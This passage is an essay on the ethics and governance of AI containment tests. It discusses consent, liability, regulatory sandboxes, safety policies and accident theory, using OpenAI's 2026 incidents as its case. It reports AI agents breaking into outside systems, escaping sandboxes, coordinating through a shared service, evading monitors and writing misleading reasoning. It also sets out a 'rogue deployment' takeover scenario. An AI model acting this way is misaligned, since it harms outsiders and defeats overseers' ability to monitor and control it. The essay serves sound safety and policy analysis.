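In medicine, the usual protection is informed consent, which means that each participant learns what the experiment involves and may refuse. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, in a textbook on engineering ethics, proposed the same principle for new technology. Van de Poel gives three reasons why informed consent doesn't work well for new technology.

Experimenters often can't identify everyone who might be affected. They also may not have the information a rational person would need in order to consent, because some of the risks are unknown. Even if they could find and inform everybody, requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefits to everyone else. This matters less when people can avoid the risk individually. For example, someone who distrusts the nanoparticles in a sunscreen can buy another brand. People living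 near a nuclear plant can't individually opt out of the risk of a meltdown.

Even near-universal agreement would not be enough. Suppose a million people are exposed to a risk and each has a 99.999 per cent chance of agreeing to it. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them agree is

0.99999^1,000,000 ≈ 0.000045,

or about one in 22,000. A rule of unanimous consent would block almost every experiment with a shared risk, including ones that nearly everybody wanted.

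Martin and Schinzinger suggested that a group of representatives could consent on behalf of people in a similar position. Van de Poel replies that if the representatives must be unanimous, any one of them can still veto the experiment. If a majority is enough, he doubts that this is still informed consent. He prefers to treat it as collective approval and add protections for people in the minority.

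### The sixteen conditions

Van de Poel started from four principles of medical ethics: non-maleficence (not inflicting harm), beneficence (doing good), respect for autonomy (protecting people's ability to choose for themselves) and justice (fair procedures and a fair distribution of burdens and benefits). He went through three codes for research on human subjects: the Nuremberg Code, which responded to Nazi experiments, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Common Rule. He found that the four principles covered nearly every obligation in them. The rest concerned who is responsible for meeting the obligations. He arrived at sixteen conditions by asking whether each group of obligations still made sense for a technology and, if not, what should replace it.

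Seven of them follow from non-maleficence:

- Before the experiment, other reasonable ways of learning about the risks must have run out.
- During it, the experimenters must monitor the risks without invading people's privacy, and be able and willing to change or stop the experiment.
- They must contain the risks "as far as reasonably possible".
- They must scale up gradually, keep the set-up flexible so that society doesn't get locked into one technology, and avoid undermining resilience, the capacity to cope with the unexpected.

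Two conditions follow from beneficence. First, it must be reasonable to expect the experiment to bring some benefit to society. The medical codes require the benefits to outweigh the risks, but van de Poel weakened this requirement because nobody can calculate the balance when some of the risks are unknown. Second, there must be a clear division of responsibility for setting up, running, monitoring and stopping the experiment. This counts as beneficence because society benefits only if somebody learns from what happens, and experiments with a technology, unlike drug trials, often have no single scientist in charge.

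Four conditions based on respect for autonomy replace individual consent. The people exposed must know about the experiment, be able to influence it and be able to withdraw from it, and democratically legitimate bodies must approve it. The last three conditions are based on justice. Vulnerable people must be excluded, receive extra protection or stand to gain particularly from the technology. Hazards and benefits must be shared fairly. Harm must be reversible, or else the victims must be compensated.

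Containment is therefore one of sixteen conditions, and it is qualified. Because van de Poel assumes that some harm may get out, most of the other conditions concern how far it could spread, who would notice and what the victims could do about it. A laboratory that spent its whole safety budget on the sandbox would satisfy one condition and could easily fail the rest. The condition on resilience is a direct warning against this. It comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who argued that efforts to prevent foreseen risks often make people less able to deal with unforeseen ones.

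### What is wrong with the list

Several of the conditions are vague. Three contain the word "reasonable" or "reasonably", and experimenters who want to go ahead will tend to find their own precautions reasonable. A laboratory could reduce this problem by defining the word in writing before each test. For instance, it could require two independent network controls and a way for staff to halt every agent within ten minutes. Someone with no stake in the result should then confirm that these precautions are enough.

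Van de Poel also doesn't rank the conditions, although they can conflict. Telling every possible target about a hacking test would respect their autonomy, but it might also help attackers. Scaling up gradually reduces harm but may delay a benefit. He treats the conditions as prima facie obligations, which hold unless a stronger moral reason overrides them. He says people should use them as a framework for argument, not as a checklist, and revise them with experience. That seems right as philosophy, but it gives little help to someone who must decide soon whether to run a test. The framework also leaves open whether meeting fourteen conditions very well can make up for failing two.

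The right to withdraw is even harder to guarantee. A patient can leave a drug trial, but if an experiment's agents might reach any computer on the internet, a company can leave only by disconnecting its own computers, and nobody can withdraw from a risk to the whole world. For collective risks, this condition has the same weakness as informed consent. A literal reading would forbid any such experiment, while a looser one would give people only the much weaker right to get the experiment stopped through some political process.

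Gradual scaling assumes that a small experiment can do only a small amount of harm. This holds for a new bus service tried in one district, but less clearly for AI, where a model can escape during a single run and a single copy can be used many times. If even the smallest version of an experiment could end in collapse, small steps offer no protection and there would be nobody left to compensate. Van de Poel's conditions weigh against such an experiment but do not absolutely prohibit it, so the argument for the safe container needs a stricter rule here than he provides.

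### A contained test that can hit strangers

OpenAI's July test probably satisfied the condition on benefits, because the company needed the results to choose protections for its public models. The test did badly on most of the other conditions.

Nobody outside OpenAI had consented to the test, individually or collectively. The staff had presumably accepted the risk to their own company, but Hugging Face and the owners of the other affected systems didn't know the test existed. No elected body had approved it or appointed anyone to approve it. By late October the company had informed more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), but telling them afterwards gave them no say in whether to take the risk.

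An elected body would also have found this difficult. In September 2026 Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that the company wanted to work with Congress on mandatory national safety requirements based on what models can do, and would support state laws until Congress acted. Such rules would give American tests some democratic approval, but Congress has no authority to accept a risk on behalf of people in France or Kenya. Governments could address this by treaty. The same month Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to share information about the dangers of AI, although Condon (2026) also quotes Trump in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* as ruling out "putting on brakes".

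A laboratory could get consent from some possible targets. Many companies already publish rules that allow outside researchers to look for flaws in their systems, within stated limits. A laboratory could ask such companies to agree that a test may spill over into their systems, pay them, and let them withdraw at any time. This would give the laboratory realistic targets whose owners had consented, but it can't replace the boundary, because an escaped agent might reach other systems.

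In practice, only OpenAI could stop the test, and the warnings it missed suggest that responsibility within the company was unclear.

The risks and benefits were also unevenly shared. OpenAI gained knowledge that would help it sell a product, while outsiders bore much of the damage. The public may also benefit if the released models are safer, and security work can help people who had no part in the experiment. In the autumn, OpenAI's agents found a serious flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression tool, while attacking the company's new containers. Reuters reports that Brotli's developers released corrected versions after OpenAI told them. But a benefit spread over millions of people doesn't compensate a company that has to rebuild its systems. Organisations with weak security are also the most likely victims, which makes them the vulnerable group in van de Poel's sense, and nobody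 gave them extra protection.

Some of the harm was reversible. A company can replace a stolen password in minutes, but it can't make someone forget copied data.

### OpenAI's pauses in training

The willingness to stop is easy to promise and expensive to demonstrate. OpenAI demonstrated it twice in 2026.

| | First pause | Second pause |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The Hugging Face break-in, and early evidence that Astra might have critical attack skill | A research model reached the internet through a configuration error on 20 September |
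| What stopped | Reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release | Training and evaluation of the most capable models, and their use inside the company |
| Length | Two weeks | Until 1 October |
| What changed | Stronger sandboxes and wider monitoring | No internet access in frontier training |
| Afterwards | The largest planned run stayed on hold | Training and internal use resumed |

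The first pause was partial. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that smaller training runs, other research and work on customer products continued. OpenAI had separately stopped its frontier models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then reviewed these jobs one at a time to decide which could resume. In mid-August, many of the jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment work.

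The second pause was broader. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that it covered reinforcement learning, evaluation and internal use of the most advanced models. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026), citing the company's incident report, traces the pause to the escape on 20 September. That escape was easy to confuse with a separate matter, because OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal government websites over the summer. In one case, agents took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, and posted it elsewhere without being asked to. Training resumed eleven days after the escape and less than a week after the public learned of the pause.

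OpenAI deserves some credit for these pauses. They delayed its most valuable work while competitors were moving fast, and the company said it expected to "hit pause" again. During the second pause, its staff had agents attack the new containers and then fixed the flaws this exposed.

Still, both pauses followed a breach, and OpenAI alone decided when each should end. Condon quotes its September condition, that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". This is a weak test when the company judging its own confidence is also losing money by waiting. In many drug trials, an independent committee reviews results as they arrive and can recommend stopping under rules the researchers wrote before enrolling the first patient. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing a single run is comparable. A similar rule for a whole training programme would name the events that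 trigger a pause and the evidence needed to end it, and would give someone outside the company a say in whether that evidence is sufficient.

Outside reviewers checked OpenAI's systems, but their review didn't decide the restart. In October, METR and Redwood Research said that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since repaired all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. According to Reuters, the reviewers had not verified the repairs.

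### Regulatory sandboxes

The EU's AI Act offers more formal outside supervision. Under Article 57, a company and a national authority agree on a plan for developing, training or testing an AI system for a limited time before it goes on the market. The authority gives guidance and looks for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. If the company can't reduce a significant risk, the authority may suspend the testing temporarily or permanently. At the end, the company receives a report it can use as evidence that its product complies with the Act.

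The main legal benefit is that a company faces no administrative fines for breaking the Act during the test, as long as it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. It remains liable for any damage it causes to others. The Act also lets participants reuse certain personal data for projects in the public interest, provided they keep the data in a technical sandbox, meaning an isolated and protected computing environment. Otherwise, the plan determines what isolation is necessary.

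The Act, as adopted in 2024, gave each member state until 2 August 2026 to have at least one such sandbox running. In May 2026, negotiators for the member states and the European Parliament agreed to move the deadline to 2 August 2027.

Companies may also test some high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, in real conditions outside a sandbox. The rules closely resemble van de Poel's conditions. An authority must approve a plan, and the test may last six months, with one extension of up to six more. The people involved must generally give informed consent and can withdraw at any time, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These protections work because the company knows who the applicants are. Nobody can list the participants in an attack test this way, because the victims would be whoever an escaped agent happened to find.

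Legal supervision and technical isolation protect against different failures. An authority can ask why a test needs reduced safeguards, require a second layer of containment and reject a reckless plan, but it can't act as fast as an agent. The advance through Hugging Face's systems took under 13 hours, which is probably less time than an official would need to draft a suspension. A sandboxed virtual machine can block forbidden connections instantly, but it can't determine whether the experiment is worth running.

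The scheme also fits high-risk experiments poorly. Participation is voluntary, and the reward is an easier route to market. A laboratory that never plans to sell a research model has little reason to apply, and the Act largely exempts research before a product's release. A licence for testing models above some level of attack capability would suit these experiments better, with an authority approving the container before the first run. Precautions could become stricter as the danger increases, as they do in biological laboratories.

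### Who should pay for a leak

Lawyers disagree about whether an AI developer should have to pay for harm that it took reasonable care to prevent. Under fault-based liability, the victim has to show that the developer was careless, while under strict liability the victim only has to show that the developer's system caused the harm.

The English case *Rylands v Fletcher*, from the 1860s, is an old precedent for strict liability when something dangerous escapes. Water from a new reservoir had flooded a neighbour's mine, and the court held that anyone who keeps something on their land that is likely to do mischief if it escapes "must keep it in at his peril". American courts apply a similar idea to unusually dangerous activities such as blasting. The reasoning suits a containment experiment well, because the experimenter chooses to create the danger and the outsiders it threatens gain nothing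 from it. The English rule would be little help to Hugging Face, since it now mainly protects interests in land.

Truby, Brown and colleagues, in *A Sandbox Approach to Regulating High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2022), worry that strict liability alone would discourage innovation, especially in small and medium-sized companies. They propose complementing it with regulatory sandboxes, where companies can test products under supervision and with safeguards before they face the full risk of paying damages. The AI Act similarly combines continued liability with relief from fines.

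Their concern is reasonable for a small company building medical software. It is much weaker for the experiments discussed here, which a few very rich laboratories run, and where discouraging some of the tests is part of the point. An invented example shows why. Suppose a test is worth $10 million to a laboratory and has a 1 per cent chance of causing $2 billion of damage to outsiders. The expected damage is

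0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million,

so the test does more harm than good on average. If victims can prove carelessness in only one case out of four, the laboratory expects to pay $5 million and will run the test. Strict liability makes it expect to pay the full $20 million, and it will either cancel the test or build a better container. But if the laboratory and its insurer could pay at most $800 million, its expected bill falls to $8 million and the test looks worthwhile again. Strict liability therefore works only for harm the laboratory can afford.

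No-fault compensation goes further and pays victims from a fund or an insurance scheme, so they don't have to sue. The United States does this for certain vaccine injuries, using a small tax on each dose. The case for doing the same with escaped agents is fairly strong. Even Hugging Face couldn't identify its intruder on its own, and a smaller victim might never find out which developer was responsible, let alone prove that it was careless. OpenAI's agents also used previously unknown flaws, so a court might decide that the developer had taken reasonable care. A fund that developers paid into would compensate the victim in either case.

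The disadvantage is that a laboratory may take less care when everyone shares the cost. The scheme would therefore have to charge more to laboratories with bad records or weak containers, and recover the money from any that had been reckless. Insurers treat dangerous drivers similarly, but they have data on millions of car accidents and only a handful of AI escapes.

Neither system can deal with collapse, because there might be no court, fund or victim left. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, suggested a partial remedy in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When a developer causes a moderate harm that could easily have been a disaster, courts would add punitive damages to reflect the disaster that didn't happen. After a break-in like the one in July, the developer could then owe far more than the cost of repairs. This would give laboratories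 a reason to take near misses seriously, but judges would have to estimate the probability of the disaster, and nobody has a good method for doing that.

European law currently offers little of this. The European Commission dropped a proposed directive on AI liability in 2025. New rules on defective products, which cover software, apply to products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. They don't require proof of fault, but they compensate only individuals, and they probably wouldn't cover a research model that nobody sells.

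### What companies require of themselves

Few legal conditions are in force, so most limits on these experiments come from the laboratories' own policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies with such a policy. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company adopted such a policy that September. Typically, a company names some dangerous abilities, tests its models for them and promises stronger protections if a model has them. The policies differ on whether the protections must be ready before release, before staff use the model, or while it is still in training.

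| Policy | Trigger | When safeguards apply |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2025) | "High" or "critical" ability in areas such as cyberattack | Before release for high ability; during development as well for critical |
| OpenAI's monitoring rule (August 2026) | Any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, when it uses tools | During reinforcement learning and evaluation |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) | A "critical capability level" | Before release; before large-scale internal use for models that could greatly speed up AI research |
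| Meta's Frontier AI Framework (2025) | A model that could uniquely enable a catastrophe | During development, which stops until Meta has reduced the risk |

In its first policy, from 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training if it couldn't put the next level of protections in place in time. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause even if its competitors did not. A laboratory therefore needs nobody's permission to withdraw the condition that would matter most in an emergency.

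Legal backing is weakest for a company's internal experiments. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. OpenAI (2026) released its *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how its practices met California and EU law. The *Frontier Governance Framework* applies to released models, and to internal ones only in some cases, where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight. OpenAI keeps the practices that go beyond the law in its Preparedness Framework. A regulator would therefore have had more rules to enforce for the public version of ChatGPT than for the research model that broke into Hugging Face.

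Policies based on ability have the same timing problem as containment levels, because the first tests of a dangerous model may run under precautions meant for safer ones. Setting a lower threshold helps, as OpenAI did when it required monitoring for every model at least as capable as Sol.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days before training resumed, would largely avoid the problem by requiring structured safety documents "before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run", whatever earlier tests have found. OpenAI describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says it is still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules. If the people who want to run the experiment also approve the document, outsiders will have no more say under the rule than they had in July.

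## Whether trust and transparency prevent collapse

OpenAI's pauses and the companies' written policies show that developers sometimes restrain themselves when no law requires it. The argument for the safe container relies on trust to sustain that restraint under competition, so that experimentation does not lead to collapse. Whether this is believable depends partly on how bad a failure must be to count as a collapse.

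### Degrees of collapse

The mildest case is a failed experiment. Agents escape or the results turn out to be worthless, but the laboratory can repair the damage, change the container and try again. The July break-in was a failure of this kind, although it harmed outsiders more than such failures usually do.

An institution fails when it can no longer do its work. A leak might bankrupt a laboratory, for example. Its staff may not be able to try again, but other people can still learn from the failure. The reactor that partly melted down at Three Mile Island in 1979 never ran again, but American power companies responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects plants and shares lessons among them.

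The worst case is a loss from which nobody can recover, such as human extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI.

People can learn from an error only if someone survives it, finds out what went wrong and has the power to act differently. This is usually possible after a failed experiment. When an institution fails, others can learn from the failure, provided the records survive and become public. Nobody can learn from an unrecoverable loss afterward, so people have to prevent such a loss without having seen one. In *We have no science of safe AI*, Janků, Reddel and colleagues argue that AI developers are badly placed to do this because they mostly fix known problems and have little theory for predicting new ones.

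The boundaries between these degrees are not sharp. A laboratory can't recall a stolen copy of a model, so even a failed experiment can have permanent effects. Agents can also build on what earlier agents left behind, as they did in July, so a small failure may make a large one more likely as well as teaching people how to avoid it.

Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, reject questions about apocalyptic future AI because such questions draw attention away from how harm arises in real systems. Their focus on real systems is good advice, since the failures of 2026 began with ordinary things like a shared service and a wrong network setting. But an ordinary fault could also start an unrecoverable loss, so their argument seems a poor reason to ignore such losses altogether.

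### Trust and trustworthiness

The philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in the BBC's 2002 Reith Lectures that people should aim to trust those who are in fact reliable and withhold trust from those who aren't, rather than simply to trust more. O'Neill also doubted that transparency would help much, because publishing more information ends secrecy but doesn't stop deception. Misplaced trust in a container is dangerous because people don't check what they already believe. Anthropic's staff trusted that a connection was closed and ran tests for months while it was open.

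The argument for the safe container involves trust in the AI system, trust in its developer, and trust between rival developers. Someone can have one kind of trust without the others. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up at full speed for much longer. A reader might reasonably trust OpenAI more for publishing this but trust its models less.

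Pachocki also reported that OpenAI is becoming less able to rely on reading its models' chain of thought. Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise those messages. The models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing their reasoning down. The evidence for trusting them is therefore getting weaker as they become more capable.

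*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) proposes that developers make verifiable claims, so that trust doesn't have to rest on good faith. These are falsifiable statements that people can assess with evidence. In the paper's comparison, passengers trust an aircraft manufacturer because of the laws, institutions and technology that keep aircraft safe, rather than because of its advertisements about safety. The paper's ten recommendations include outside audits, rewards for people who report safety flaws, shared records of incidents, logs that investigators can follow, and precise measurement of the computing power a project uses.

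Applied to containment, the idea might look like this:

| Trust in | Promise that requires good faith | Claim that outsiders could check | What the check would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system | The model respects its limits | The model attacked none of 1,000 planted targets outside its task | Situations that nobody planted |
| The developer | We take containment seriously | An outside team tried every listed route out of the container and failed | Routes missing from the list |
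| A rival | We will pause if others do | Meters on the company's chips show that the training run has stopped | Small experiments, or work on other chips |

Brundage and colleagues accept that some important claims can't be verified and that verification alone wouldn't make developers responsible. If rival companies would each gladly pause as long as the others did, proof that the others had paused might be enough. But if each would rather keep going while the others paused, verification would only expose cheating, and somebody would still have to punish it.

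Trust can also come to replace verification. Brundage and colleagues cite recent airline crashes as a reminder that even aviation's safety system is imperfect. Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, describe how the American aviation regulator's trust in Boeing contributed to the two 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis that the regulator was supposed to oversee, and after decades of mostly successful cooperation, trust had replaced independent checks.

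There are small signs of movement towards checkable claims. In November 2026 OpenAI published internal measurements of how well its models predict text, which Pachocki proposed as a common yardstick for safety standards. Pachocki acknowledged that this showed competitors where the company stood. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger thezvi (2026) thanked OpenAI for publishing the figures despite this. But outsiders can verify a company's figures only if they can repeat the measurements.

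### The arithmetic of repeated risk

Suppose that each experiment carries a small chance of ruin, meaning a loss nobody can recover from. Let *p*₁ be the chance in the first experiment, *p*₂ the chance in the second if the first did not end in ruin, and so on. Then

*P*(never ruined) = (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…

When the individual risks are small, the chance of survival is close to e^−(*p*₁ + *p*₂ + *p*₃ + …), so it depends on the sum of all the risks.

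If the risk of ruin stays at 0.1 per cent per experiment, the chance of ruin is about 10 per cent over 100 experiments and about 63 per cent over 1,000 (1 − 0.999^1000), and ruin is certain if the experiments never end.

The result can be very different if people learn from each experiment. Suppose that the risk starts at *r* and falls by a fraction *f* each time. Then the sum of the risks is

*r* + *r*(1 − *f*) + *r*(1 − *f*)² + … = *r*/*f*.

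The chance of avoiding ruin depends on how quickly repairs reduce the risk, as well as on whether they continue. If the risk starts at 1 per cent and falls by 10 per cent with each experiment, the risks sum to 0.01/0.1 = 0.1, and the chance of never being ruined is about 90 per cent, even if the experiments go on for ever. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent each time, the sum is 1 and the chance is about 37 per cent. Ruin is then more likely than survival, even though every experiment is safer than the one before and the risk eventually almost disappears.

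Growing capability counteracts the safety gains from trust and transparency. If openness leads to repairs that cut the risk of ruin by 5 per cent after each experiment, while better models raise it by 3 per cent, the risk is multiplied by 0.95 × 1.03 = 0.9785 each time. With a starting risk of 1 per cent, the chance of never being ruined is about 63 per cent. If better models raise the risk by 6 per cent instead, the multiplier is 0.95 × 1.06 = 1.007, so the risk grows, and ruin becomes more likely than not within 57 experiments.

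All these numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. The real risk would also change in jumps, for instance when a laboratory starts testing a much stronger model. The calculation does show that openness has to lower the risk faster than growing capability raises it. It also shows that running fewer dangerous experiments helps, even if nobody learns anything from them.

### What accident researchers disagree about

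Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984), written partly in response to Three Mile Island, gives a reason to doubt that people can always learn fast enough. Perrow argued that serious accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in complex ways that operators can't foresee and are so tightly coupled that one failure leads to the next before anyone can step in. At Three Mile Island, a relief valve stuck open, the instruments gave partly contradictory readings, and the operators acted on a false picture of the reactor.

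Reorganising doesn't easily solve this. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021) explains that decentralising an organisation loosens the coupling but adds complexity, while centralising it reduces complexity but tightens the coupling. Perrow concluded that society should abandon some technologies, including nuclear power, because their accidents would be inevitable and catastrophic.

AI seems to fit Perrow's theory of normal accidents. According to *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Matthijs Maas argued in 2018 that AI systems are prone to such accidents because they are complex, opaque and fast, and because their designers have competing aims and are racing one another. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that anyone who applies the theory to a particular AI system has to show which interactions matter.

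The July incident is fairly easy to judge. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone found a way to communicate through a shared package service and combined their discoveries in ways nobody had planned for. The attack also moved faster than an organisation normally makes decisions. But staff had seen warnings weeks earlier and could have stopped the tests, so the accident was hardly inevitable. Anthropic's open connection was simpler still. Similarly, *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) notes that Perrow blamed some disasters on serious management failures and did not count them as normal accidents.

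Other researchers, including Todd LaPorte, Gene Rochlin and Karlene Roberts, studied how the organisations that run nuclear power plants, aircraft carriers and the electrical grid avoid accidents, as Dietterich (2018) describes in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations*. These "high-reliability organisations" treat small errors as signs of larger problems and distrust simple explanations. They pay close attention to operations, practise improvising, and let the people with the most relevant expertise decide, whatever their rank. On an American aircraft carrier, even a junior member of the deck crew can stop a landing.

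This research is encouraging because such organisations learn from near misses, since catastrophes would be too harmful to learn from. An AI laboratory could copy many of their habits, but would find their circumstances harder to reproduce. An aircraft carrier's crew practises the same operation thousands of times with aircraft that change slowly, while a laboratory may be testing a new kind of model every few months.

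Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), a history of accidents and near misses with American nuclear weapons. He found so many close calls that Perrow's theory looked stronger, even though no weapon had exploded by accident, which seemed to favour the optimists. It is hard to tell which theory is right from a dangerous system's long safe record, because both allow for one.

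The sociologist Diane Vaughan gave a different explanation of why organisations miss warnings, based on the Challenger disaster of 1986. Engineers had known for years that the seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets were eroding. Each time a shuttle returned safely, the erosion seemed more acceptable. The night before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that the seals might fail in the cold. Managers overruled them, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan called this gradual acceptance of a known fault the "normalisation of deviance". It did not require anyone to be careless about safety, since the managers sincerely believed that the launch was safe.

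Barkett and colleagues apply this to AI laboratories and identify four causes of such drift:

- Pressure to produce makes people who urge caution prove that something is dangerous, when others should have to prove that it is safe.
- Past success looks like proof of safety.
- Warnings get lost between departments.
- Outside overseers come to depend on the organisation they oversee.

OpenAI's handling of the agents' message board between May and July resembles this pattern over a shorter period. Staff saw forbidden behaviour, no disaster followed, and the tests continued.

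Still, Barkett and colleagues chose three cases that ended in disaster, and they acknowledge that such cases show how drift works but not how often it ends badly. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found the same dynamics in every industry it covered, including aviation and health care. That suggests drift is common, but also that most organisations survive it.

The absence of disaster is evidence of safety, though often very weak evidence, so they go a little too far when they call that inference "logically invalid". Suppose someone thinks a container is equally likely to carry no risk of ruin or a 0.2 per cent risk per experiment. After 100 experiments without ruin, that person should be about 55 per cent confident that the container is safe, up from 50. The evidence is also unusual, because nobody will be around to read a record that includes an unrecoverable loss.

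### Whether small failures lead to repair

Supporters of the safe container can make a good case from what happened after July. OpenAI disclosed its failure, which led Anthropic to search its own records, and both companies rebuilt their containers. OpenAI's next model did much better on several tests of whether it would attack forbidden targets. Air travel is a precedent for learning from disclosed failures, since it became much safer over decades in which investigators published the causes of crashes.

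Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Catastrophic Liability* that documentation can reduce a responsible developer's legal costs as well as improve safety. They point out that American courts can find a company negligent for failing to take reasonable precautions, even if nobody else in its industry takes them. In a 1932 case, the court blamed the owners of a tugboat for not having a working radio receiver, although most tugboats had none. A developer with thorough records of its safety decisions can show that it took care. Lower legal costs would partly offset the incentive not to look for incidents, but only for companies that expect the records to make them look good.

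The argument that trust and transparency don't prevent collapse starts with competition. A company that stops to repair its container bears all the losses from the delay, while everyone benefits from avoiding a collapse. Kroll and colleagues add that in major disasters people often knew about the hazards beforehand and failed to act for organisational, political or economic reasons. Those organisations wouldn't have learned much from disclosure. According to research that Kierans and colleagues cite, Japan's system for governing nuclear power encouraged the "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable facts before the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident, even though companies followed the formal procedures.

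Hidden failures are a more serious problem because they can make the risk seem to fall while it rises. Suppose a laboratory has 100 incidents in one year and detects 80 per cent of them. The next year it has 150 but detects only 40 per cent because its models have become better at concealment. The number it can disclose has dropped from 80 to 60, so even an honest laboratory would report an improvement. Pachocki's account of weakening monitoring suggests that this could happen in practice.

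Finally, laboratories may keep a container in use indefinitely. If repairs eventually reduce the chance of ruin to 0.01 per cent per experiment but no further, another 10,000 experiments would again make ruin about 63 per cent likely. The risk may even rise over time, since software ages, staff leave and the models inside become stronger. Safety cases with an expiry date would limit this danger.

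The optimistic case seems right about failures that people can see and survive. It applies to unrecoverable losses only if smaller failures are similar enough to teach people how to prevent such losses, and nobody has shown that they are.

### What people inside the laboratories think

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on an open letter from employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. The letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), later had 1,171 signatures. The signatories warned that AI might soon automate AI research and that capabilities could then grow faster than anyone's ability to understand or control them. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier", but did not ask for an immediate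 pause.

The letter describes rival companies and countries as each under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and it acknowledges that the tools for slowing down together don't exist yet. Leo Gao of OpenAI added in a personal comment that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to help establish common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows the others also see a possible need to coordinate.

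The letter's signatories included Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who have more power than almost anyone to slow their own companies down. Their signatures are strong evidence that goodwill alone won't hold back the competition, although signing a letter takes little effort and the more than one thousand signatories are a small share of these companies' employees. A sceptic could reply that executives find it convenient to blame their rivals, especially as OpenAI's two pauses showed that a company can stop briefly by itself. In September OpenAI promised to work with other laboratories on voluntary standards even without government support, and to argue for international rules on when development should slow or stop. The letter asked for tools like these, and building them would be better evidence of OpenAI's commitment than promising to.

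In September, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had taken problematic steps, such as escaping sandboxes or trying to avoid monitors. Many of these incidents weren't public. The total includes failed attempts and tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most of the incidents had caused no known external harm. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, for example, tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5 per cent of runs in an experiment where it couldn't complete the task any other way.

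A company can learn a lot from tens of thousands of small failures, but it also has to treat most of them as routine, which is how the normalisation of deviance begins. Some people at OpenAI told Mills that they expected better controls to make future incidents milder than the July break-in. Other executives and researchers had little confidence that companies could prevent every kind of misbehaviour, because a model that keeps trying may find a method that no human has thought of.

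Two months later, more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates told Mills (2026, *Scoop*) that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest unreleased models could be released safely. The models were hard or impossible to control in internal tests, and the most advanced sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version for the monitors. Some insiders thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Some employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

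These sources were anonymous, and people with serious worries are more likely to talk to a reporter, so the article can't show how widespread the doubts are. But it does show that some of the people who know the developers best have little trust in them. It also weakens the idea that a laboratory can solve the problem by keeping a model to itself. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and added that the company might slow down or hold back even to its own disadvantage. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

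Pachocki gives the best reason not to simply stop: the world may need powerful, well-aligned AI to defend itself against dangerous AI built by others. If so, the total risk could increase if the most careful developer paused, although Pachocki also warns against using this argument to excuse recklessness.

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators of the July incident, wrote in a personal capacity in August that it was more than halfway from the cheating known six months earlier to a full AI takeover. Cotra expected that within six months leading models would probably be able to set up a "rogue deployment", in which copies keep running secretly inside an AI company and outside its control. These copies could weaken the systems meant to detect them and recruit each new generation of models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, they might eventually control how it built later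 models. By then governments and armed forces could depend on those models too.

Cotra's estimate of "more than halfway" is a personal judgement, since nobody can measure how close a takeover is. The agents in July were trying to pass a test, and Anthropic found no sign that the models in its own incidents had goals of their own. Seizing control of a company would take much more than cheating in a test, and people could interrupt the process at many points.

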